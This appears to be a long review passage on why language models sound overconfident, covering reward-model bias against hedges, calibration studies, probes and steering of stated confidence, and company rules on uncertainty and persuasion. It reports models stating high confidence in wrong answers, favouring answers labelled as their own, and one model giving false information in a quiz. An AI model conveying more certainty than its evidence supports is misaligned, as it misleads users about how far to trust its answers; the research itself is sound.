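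Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example answers used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained on preferences used more strengtheners. Llama 2's base and chat models showed the same reversal, but the chat models had been through both kinds of post-training, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

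The finished models rarely expressed doubt unprompted. Zhou and colleagues put questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt. Across the other prompts, most of which asked for such markers, 20% of answers had strengtheners (markers of certainty) and 14% had weakeners (markers of doubt). Answers with strengtheners were right more often than those with weakeners, 53% of the time compared with 32%, but confident wording was still a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

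### Readers take a plain statement as a sure one

A model can sound sure without emphatic words. Zhou and colleagues showed this by giving 25 people obscure questions about capital cities, along with only the first words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. People chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that opened with an expression of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and nearly 90% of the plain ones. When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Training that only removes hedges can therefore make a model sound about as sure as training that adds expressions of certainty.

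In three further versions, each with 25 new people, participants saw Marvin's full answer and learned the result after each of 50 rounds. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and weakeners only for wrong ones, people made the right choice 97% of the time.

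The second version put five confident wrong answers into the first 20 rounds. People relied on 73% of these, and their accuracy in those rounds was 76%. It rose only to 86% in the last 30 rounds, even though Marvin's wording was accurate again. People also began to rely on some hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The third version instead put five hedged right answers into the first 20 rounds. Accuracy in those rounds was lower, at 66%, but it recovered to 98% afterwards, so a few overconfident errors reduced accuracy for longer than a few underconfident ones.

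The groups were small and American. Zhou and colleagues also excluded the worst-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who were not trying, so the rest probably look slightly more skilful than ordinary users. The questions were chosen to be too hard for most people, so participants had little to go on but Marvin's wording, unlike someone who knows the subject.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

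Writers tend to hedge when they are unsure, and unsure writers are wrong more often. Raters in Zhou and colleagues' preference data may therefore have rejected many hedged texts because they were worse, rather than because they were hedged. To rule this out, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only the wording.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including OpenAssistant's and the top model in a public ranking. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". A sensible reward model would score direct right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All five models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models'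 accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers before it computes the reward. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain answers, took the difference as the "hedging direction", and removed that component from the list for every new answer. This reduced the bias in all five models. After the correction, each model tended to favour direct answers on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those it had ranked incorrectly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They did not train an assistant with the corrected rewards, so it is unclear whether one would hedge in the right places.

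### Stated confidence before and after preference training

The same pressure affects how models rate their own confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked two open models, each before and after preference training, to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a fairly broad range of scores, while the later ones gave mostly scores near the top.

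To find the cause, Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had compared and added a random confidence score to each answer, from 0 to 3 for low or from 7 to 10 for high. The reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher reward with a high score than with a low one, even if people had rejected it. When the rejected answer had a high score and the preferred answer a low one, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than before. Ordinary preference data contain few explicit confidence scores, so the reward model has not learned to penalize a high score on a bad answer.

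Leng and colleagues say that standard preference training also worsened calibration, but their results are more mixed. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in more than half of their 24 comparisons (two models on six tests, with two styles of prompt). For example, when Llama 3 8B worked step by step on school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 55% before preference training to 74% after, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If it was overconfident throughout, those figures imply that its average stated confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. The model sounded slightly surer, but it was better calibrated because it got more answers right.

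### A reward that depends on stated confidence

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it favours high scores on answers people chose and low scores on answers they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output. It removes the confidence score from the answer, computes the reward r̂ for the rest, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards:

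r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the average reward is 1.0 and a good answer gets 1.5. Stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 1.9, and stating 20% lowers it to 1.2. For a poor answer that gets 0.5, stating 90% lowers the reward to 0.1, and stating 20% raises it to 0.8. The model therefore gains by sounding sure of good answers and unsure of poor ones.

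The correction helped most where the models were already fairly accurate. On the common-sense test with direct answers, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.17 under standard training to 0.05, with accuracy almost unchanged at 77%. However, the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one stayed at 58%, so the correction had mostly lowered the model's confidence overall without making it a better guide to which answers were right. On the mathematics problems without step-by-step working, the model got only 10% right and its ECE was still 0.80, so its average stated confidence was still about 90%.

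Two weaknesses in the formula may explain this. It treats an answer as good if the reward model scores it highly, whether or not the answer is correct. It is also not a proper scoring rule, so a model that is right 60% of the time has no incentive to state 60% confidence. The bonus changes linearly with the stated confidence, s, so stating 100% earns the most when the expected reward is above average, and stating 0% earns the most when it is below average.

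### Which stage of post-training does the damage

Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, as well as the confidence it expresses in words and numbers. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that preference collapse, in which a model learns to put nearly all its probability on the preferred response, carries over to multiple-choice questions. The model then puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. Four preference-trained open models had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.14 and 0.20 on multiple-choice questions. Further training on 3,000 questions with their correct answers reduced these to between 0.02 and 0.07 and slightly increased accuracy.

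Xiao and colleagues describe the problem as universal, but they picked those four models partly for their poor calibration. Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B did reasonably well in their tests, so they used a different version. Preference training evidently can damage calibration a lot, though how much depends on how developers do it.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences. The preference-trained version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The paper's explanation is that the first two stages use log-loss, a proper scoring rule, while direct preference optimisation does not.

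However, the older *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that preference training did not significantly worsen the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model that had already learned from example answers, even after three passes through the data. Both results could hold if the effect on calibration depends on the training method, particularly on how strongly preference training pushes the model away from its starting point. Together, they rule out attributing all of the overconfidence in finished models to human preferences.

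### Six models before and after post-training

In the broadest recent comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models from three families. They tested the base version of each model, and tested the post-trained version both with the question as ordinary text and in the usual chat format, where markers separate the user's words from the assistant's. The table shows the ECE of the models' answer probabilities on MMLU.

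| Model | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised the ECE of every model, by 0.13 on average. It also worsened the Brier score by 0.065 and raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The chat format added another 0.03 to the ECE, worsened the Brier score by a further 0.015, and raised accuracy by another 1.1 points. Unlike in the Llama 3 mathematics example, confidence rose more than accuracy. After post-training, the larger model in each family had a smaller ECE than the smaller model, but the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B still nearly doubled.

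Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. In the chat format, it got 42% of the questions wrong and its expected calibration error (ECE) was also 0.42, which is what a model would score if it gave nearly 100% probability to every answer it picked.

These models went through the developers' full post-training process, which can include example answers, preference training and automatic grading. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of post-training and doesn't show how much of the damage comes from human preferences.

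The chat versions were also worse calibrated than the base models when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted them for their confidence. This held for all three measures they tried: the probability of the token "true", a percentage, and a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". For percentages, Qwen3 30B's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.40 as a base model and 0.68 in the chat format.

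### More confidence in an answer labelled as its own

In a further test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model a question and a proposed answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The test had two versions with the same question and answer. One put the answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and the other put it in the user's message.

The models gave higher confidence to the answer labelled as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 by stated percentages and 27 by phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this *ownership bias*. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. They attribute the bias to the model treating an answer in its own turn as one it must have had grounds to give.

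That inference would be reasonable in ordinary use, since a model's own answers are right more often than random ones. It was a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers put all four options into the assistant's turn one after another, including options the model would never have chosen. The model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The total ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answers were labelled as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user.

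The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and on factual questions without listed options. The extra confidence again came with worse calibration, so the model's better answers did not fully justify it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on MMLU, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

This suggests a simple fix. After the model answers, the software pastes the answer into a new user message and asks how likely it is to be correct. For the six open models on MMLU, this lowered the ECE by an average of 0.10 for the probability of "true", 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. Some of that improvement is easy to get, however, because three of the four options are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence across the board will lower the ECE. The fix also leaves the original answer unchanged, so it doesn't help someone who reads "The bridge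 opened in 1931" and never asks for a second opinion.

### Asking the model or reading its probabilities

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether asking a model how confident it is works better than reading its probabilities, which post-training may distort. On three sets of factual questions, the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than their probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

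Tian and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the finding that post-training harms calibration. They compared two measures of confidence in the same finished models, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. Stated confidence can be the better measure even when both are poor. A lower expected calibration error also doesn't guarantee that the confidence score helps a user decide which answers to doubt.

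*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence also differed widely and consistently between models, so a user who saw "90%" would have learned more about which model had answered than about whether the answer was right. The task is narrow and unusual, so these results may not hold for ordinary factual questions.

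### What outsiders cannot check in closed models

For closed models, the main evidence on preference training comes from their developers. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before preference training and much less so afterwards. Outsiders can't repeat that comparison on current systems such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, because the companies don't release the base models. The test of GPT-5.2 shows that the model has ownership bias, but not which stage of training produced the bias.

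Outside researchers also can't examine the reward models that closed developers use. All five that Fein and colleagues tested are public, and the four newer ones have at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Closed developers may use larger reward models, give raters different instructions, or use rewards that already account for hedging.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the decline in calibration to neglect, because training improves what developers measure and they generally don't measure calibration. Earlier work on length bias gives some reason to think that attention would help. Older reward models were known for favouring long answers, so developers chose training data to remove that bias. Several of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested have the opposite bias and sometimes favour a short wrong answer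 over a long right one.

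## Why stated confidence departs from accuracy and from internal confidence

Post-training helps explain why models state high confidence, but not how they produce a confidence figure when a user asks for one. If the figure reflected the model's internal confidence, it should be lower on harder questions and fall after a run of poor answers. Researchers have tested this by giving people and models the same questions and, more recently, by examining and altering the models' networks.

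### People and models on the same questions

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people and chatbots play three games, predict their scores beforehand and estimate them afterwards. Players saw the right answers in a short practice round but got no feedback in the main one.

In the first game, players guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. People predicted they would get an average of 13.1 right, got 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT predicted 13.2, got 12.5, and afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini predicted 10.0, got fewer than one right, and afterwards estimated 14.4.

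Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the study, reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations. The results of the second game, which had 22 two-option trivia questions, don't support this.

| Player | Right answers | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
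| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their real scores, while people's moved further away. People ended up believing they had got fewer than 11 right, the score someone would get by tossing a coin. In the third game, which had 30 questions about an unnamed university, people's estimates became more accurate again, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's rose even further above their scores. ChatGPT and Gemini therefore never lowered their estimates after a poor performance, but not every model had this fault.

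Cash and colleagues suggest that people judge their performance partly by how it felt, for instance by how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots lack such experiences. But on individual trivia questions, people's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one was 50% for people, 48% for Haiku and 65% for Sonnet.

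*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference between people and models. The researchers generated 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning problems by applying logical rules to facts from Wikidata, a public database, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-3.5 got 35% right and OpenAI's o1 got 73%, but their average stated confidence was almost the same, at 94% and 95%. People who answered a sample of the problems got 66% right and stated an average confidence of 70%. Their most common rating was 50%, which on a yes-or-no question means they were guessing.

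The models' confidence ratings were somewhat informative. When GPT-4o stated 100% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell by about 2.6 percentage points for each point below 100, so a stated 90% meant about 54% accuracy. Sun and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least able people overestimate themselves the most. A simpler description is that GPT-4o compressed its ratings into the top of the scale. A user who knew how the ratings mapped to accuracy could correct for this, but the ratings explained only about 7% of the variation in whether answers were right.

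The excerpted results of *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* point the same way for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

The language models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. It also changed when the prompt told the models to answer as an expert or a layperson, while their accuracy stayed the same.

Sun and colleagues also tested how a model's answer affects people's own confidence. Participants answered a question and rated their confidence. Some then saw a model's answer, others saw the answer with the model's stated confidence, and all could revise. Seeing the answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. It also raised their overconfidence, which started at about 4 points. The increase was 4.2 points for people who saw only the answer and 7.6 points for those who also saw the model's confidence. Adding the confidence score did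 not significantly improve accuracy.

Nearly all of the harm came from answers that the model gave a confidence score between 80% and 90%. These answers did not make people more accurate, but they raised people's overconfidence by 13 points, or 16 if the score was visible. This is unwarranted persuasion as defined earlier. GPT-4o's answers with a score of 85% were correct only about 41% of the time. Answers scored above 90%, shown without the score, made people about 10 points more accurate and hardly changed their overconfidence.

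### Debates in which both sides expect to win

A model may have no way to check an obscure fact, but it can know that only one side will win a debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models and had each debater privately rate its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. The average rating rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing speech. The two sides' ratings should add up to about 100%, but in 61.7% of the debates both final ratings were 75% or higher.

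To rule out real differences in skill, Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. The average rating still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose less, from 50.0% to 57.1%.

The models may have been overconfident partly because of when they gave their ratings. Each model rated its chances after writing its own speech but before seeing the opponent's speech for that round, so it had always read one more speech from its own side. A careful debater would allow for the unseen reply. Ownership bias, the extra confidence that models give to text labelled as their own, would also raise the ratings. College debaters in an earlier study were overconfident at the start of a debate too, giving themselves an average 65% chance of winning, but their ratings varied far more than the models' did.

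### Information that the stated score leaves out

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer the token is represented by a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers check whether these contain information about accuracy by training a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations. They choose weights that make the sum high for right answers and low for wrong ones, then test the probe on new questions.

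Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared such probes with the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and a right answer had a 55% chance of getting a higher score than a wrong one. That figure was 70% for a measure based on the model's token probabilities, 80% for a probe in the last layer, and 84% for a probe in a middle layer.

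*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains it tested, though only modestly in mathematics. The probes' calibration often got worse in the final layers, just before the model produces its words. Larger models show a similar gap. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models including GPT-4 consistently stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones.

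The probe's success shows that the model's activations contain information that helps predict errors, but not that the model can use this information to recognize its errors when rating itself. Researchers train the probe with an answer key, which the model does not have. The probe may also be picking up something as simple as the topic or difficulty of the question.

### Accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions

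In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe on a model's activations to predict how often it would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5 7B. Moving the activations along the stated-confidence direction would therefore leave the accuracy probe's reading almost unchanged.

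This finding is not very surprising, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The two probes also used activations from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating. Another method compared average activations for high and low cases. With that method, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it answered and rated itself in the same response. Miao and Ungar call this the *reasoning contamination effect*, and it is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate step.

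Miao and Ungar then tested whether the stated-confidence direction affects what the model writes. While the model rated itself, they added or subtracted a multiple of that direction, a technique called *steering*. On MMLU questions, this moved the average stated confidence of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.5% up to 88.3% or down to 18.9%. Subtracting the same base-model direction in the post-trained version lowered its average from 87.8% to 11.4%, so post-training had evidently not removed this mechanism. When they used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer, calibration error fell to between a quarter and a seventh of its previous level.

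### The components that raise the score

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. They asked Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 99. When a model answered wrongly, they copied the conversation and replaced the wrong answer with the right one. They searched for these parts in the cases where the swap sharply lowered confidence, because in those cases the model had been sure of its wrong answer.

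Zhao and colleagues measured confidence as the model's preference for high scores, such as 90, over low ones, such as 10. They calculated the importance of each connection in the network by multiplying the difference in its signal between the two conversations by the sensitivity of the confidence measure to that signal. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same for all three sets of questions. Disabling the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, removed between 74% and 79% of the preference for high scores.

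Next, they steered the top ten components away from overconfidence while the model rated itself. On PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure facts, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama and from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen. It fell less on MMLU, from 0.17 to 0.07 for Llama and from 0.28 to 0.19 for Qwen.

Llama's near-perfect ECE needs careful interpretation, because the steering strength that produced it gave a worse Brier score (0.161) than milder steering did (0.146, with an ECE of 0.06). The stronger steering probably pushed most confidence scores down towards the model's average accuracy, which is enough for a low ECE.

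In a further test, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's answers with different ones. For example, when Qwen gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they changed it to "politician", which is correct, "priest", which is wrong but plausible, or "board game", which is not an occupation. Across many such questions, all three kinds of replacement lowered confidence by similar amounts, and the search found mostly the same components each time. The components therefore seem to raise confidence in the answer the model gave, whether or not it is correct.

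That conclusion applies only to the cases Zhao and colleagues selected. They had set aside the questions on which the right answer raised confidence. When they searched those, they found a completely different top ten parts of the network, so other parts may respond to whether an answer is correct.

### Readiness to stand by an answer

The studies of separate directions and overconfident components used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger and may not share these mechanisms, and outsiders can't look for them in closed models, whose activations they can't read. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, using a method that mostly needs no access to activations.

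Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was given its answer again and chose either to pass it on to an imaginary user or to respond "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities predicted the choice and the answer's correctness about equally well.

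This difference could arise simply because a model answers whenever its confidence passes some threshold. Its confidence would then predict the choice to answer more accurately than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, in the four models that did not reason before answering. What remained still predicted the choice, with a median of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Stated confidence thus seems to include a readiness to answer that has little to do with the evidence.

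The difference was about as large in the four reasoning models, but in four of seven comparisons their stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. These models' uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning, and the probability of the final answer captures little of it. Stated confidence can therefore be the most useful signal available, even though it partly measures something else.

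Kumaran also found that a probe inside Gemma 4 31B, placed just after the answer, predicted whether the model would later choose to give or withhold that answer. It scored 0.94, even though the question about giving or withholding came later in the prompt. A similar probe for correctness scored only 0.66. This fits earlier work by Kumaran and others, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). Miao and Ungar summarise that paper as showing that models store a confidence signal next to the answer and retrieve it later.

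### Whether reasoning models' wording matches their internal confidence

Most users never ask for a confidence score, so the certainty of ordinary wording matters more to them. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measured how faithfully seven open models expressed their confidence as they worked through mathematical, scientific and legal problems. Another model rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. A step's faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between that rating and the tested model's internal confidence, so a step rated 0.9 when internal confidence is 0.6 scores 0.7.

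In the main comparison, average faithfulness ranged from about 0.64 to 0.79. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 76% of legal problems right and 6% of Humanity's Last Exam, but it sounded almost equally decisive on both, with ratings of 0.67 and 0.68.

The result depends heavily on how researchers measure internal confidence. Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on how often the model repeated a step when it tried again. The higher figure may partly reflect predictable phrasing, the problem Terranova and colleagues found with averaging token probabilities.

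Training a model to reason can also make its wording less confident than its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one measure of internal confidence stayed almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.93. Faithfulness, or how well the wording matches internal confidence, fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The model had learned a hesitant style, with second thoughts and corrections. Prompts asking for more faithful wording made almost no difference on average in the reasoning models.

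These results mostly come from models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Gani and colleagues tested the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but on only two datasets and with one measure of confidence. They also scored the models' written reasoning, which many chatbots show users only in part or not at all.

### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If its "perhaps" always went with an internal confidence of 0.8, users could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. They measured a model's internal confidence in each sentence by how many of its repeated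 answers did not contradict it, then averaged that confidence across the sentences containing each hedge.

Within one dataset, the averages were fairly stable. For GPT-5, the average for a phrase differed from the internal confidence in new sentences by 0.11. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to 0.26. If GPT-5's "probably" meant 0.7 on one kind of question, a user who assumed the same on another kind would typically be off by about 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but it also distinguished less between phrases, whose averages within a dataset typically varied by only 8% of the mean.

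For some models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. Liu and Cohan found that most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but they had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the consistency of the ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time.

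## How tone, format and company rules shape how sure a model sounds

Companies can influence how often their models use words like "probably". OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a description of how their models should behave, with rules on expressing uncertainty and persuading people. They also adjust their models' tone, which can affect how accurate the answers are and how readily people believe them.

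### Published rules on uncertainty

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks models to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The same degree of doubt might therefore need a hedge in an answer about a drug dose but not in one about a film's release date. Models should use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. They should give a range or a round number when unsure of a quantity. For example, a model may write that 100–150 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not that 127 did.

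Everyday phrases suit a conversation, but neither people nor models use them for consistent levels of confidence.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official body. Anthropic also wants the model to express that uncertainty faithfully, so that it "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

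Both companies also object to excessive hedging. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, OpenAI wants a plain yes and counts "This is a complex question" as a violation. Anthropic uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for "giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people". A model that hedged every sentence out of habit would break the rule against conveying too little confidence, but it would not be guilty of epistemic cowardice, because the hedging would not be deliberate.

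OpenAI illustrates the balance with MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a standard formula produces from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model that has memorised it should give it without hedging, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. For the hash of "gremlin", which it probably hasn't memorised, the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even after "I believe", and is worse without the hedge.

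### When a hedge is worth more than a plain answer

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, this ranking puts "I don't know" above a wrong answer and separates hedged answers from confident ones. But it doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, and those differences determine when a model should hedge.

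Suppose a plain answer scores 2 points if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 1 or −1, and declining to answer scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, a plain answer has an expected score of 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. A hedged answer has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is half as much. Whenever answering has a higher expected score than declining, a plain answer therefore beats a hedged one, so a model trying to maximize its score should never hedge.

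If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of 2, the plain answer's expected score becomes 6p − 4. The model should then answer plainly when p is above 0.75, hedge when it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and decline when it is below 0.5. Both penalties fit OpenAI's ranking, so a developer could follow it exactly, choose the 2-point penalty, and train a model that never hedges.

On some measures, models have moved closer to following these rules. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions, while the older o4-mini usually guessed, and this is mostly an improvement under OpenAI's ranking. But leading models still answered too often when the prompt stated a heavy penalty for errors, and the SimpleQA scores don't show whether the models hedged the right answers.

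OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes the Spec as an outline of "intended model behavior", so the Spec is not evidence of what models do. The rule on uncertainty is only a "guideline", the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, while the rule against lying is one level higher. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specs. A useful report on the uncertainty rules would compare how certain a model sounds with how accurate it is.

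### Why companies remove caveats

Many users find frequent caveats annoying. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". It said the changes reflected user feedback and that the model had also become more accurate, which would justify removing some caveats. The update was one of five changes to the tone or style of its Instant models that OpenAI announced between January and May 2026. The announcements include no measurements of calibration or perceived confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the removed caveats were unnecessary.

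Hedging every answer doesn't help a reader tell which ones are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 70 are right. If it hedges all of them or none of them, the reader knows only that each answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it instead hedges 40 answers, of which 16 are right, and states the other 60 plainly, of which 54 are right, then a plain answer has a 90% chance of being right and a hedged one has a 40% chance. A reader who checks only the 40 hedged answers will find 24 of the 30 errors, compared with about 12 if they check 40 answers at random.

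Zhou and colleagues found that people tend to look up the answer themselves when a model hedges, so a chatbot that hedged every answer would also save them little time.

But user feedback is a poor way to decide which caveats to remove. A caveat is a small nuisance every time it appears, while its benefit often goes unnoticed. Someone who reads "The bridge opened in 1931" and never checks the date will not complain that the answer lacked a caveat. A company that acts on complaints will therefore tend to remove useful caveats along with useless ones.

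### Rules on persuasion

OpenAI forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". By default, a model may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not try to persuade the user. Anthropic lets Claude change people's beliefs by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society.

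Both companies allow persuasion on request. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. A developer can also instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic does not consider a persuasive essay a lie if the user asked for it, since the user and Claude both know it may not reflect Claude's views. The rules therefore restrict persuasion that the model starts on its own more than persuasion that someone requests, and most experiments test the requested kind.

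Anthropic bars operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, from having it give users false information that could deceive them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something similar in Liu and colleagues' quiz when it said Darwin was on HMS Endeavour, though that model came out before the constitution. When a model is simply mistaken and nobody has asked it to persuade, the rules on persuasion offer little protection, so the reader depends on the rules about uncertainty.

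### Training models to be warm

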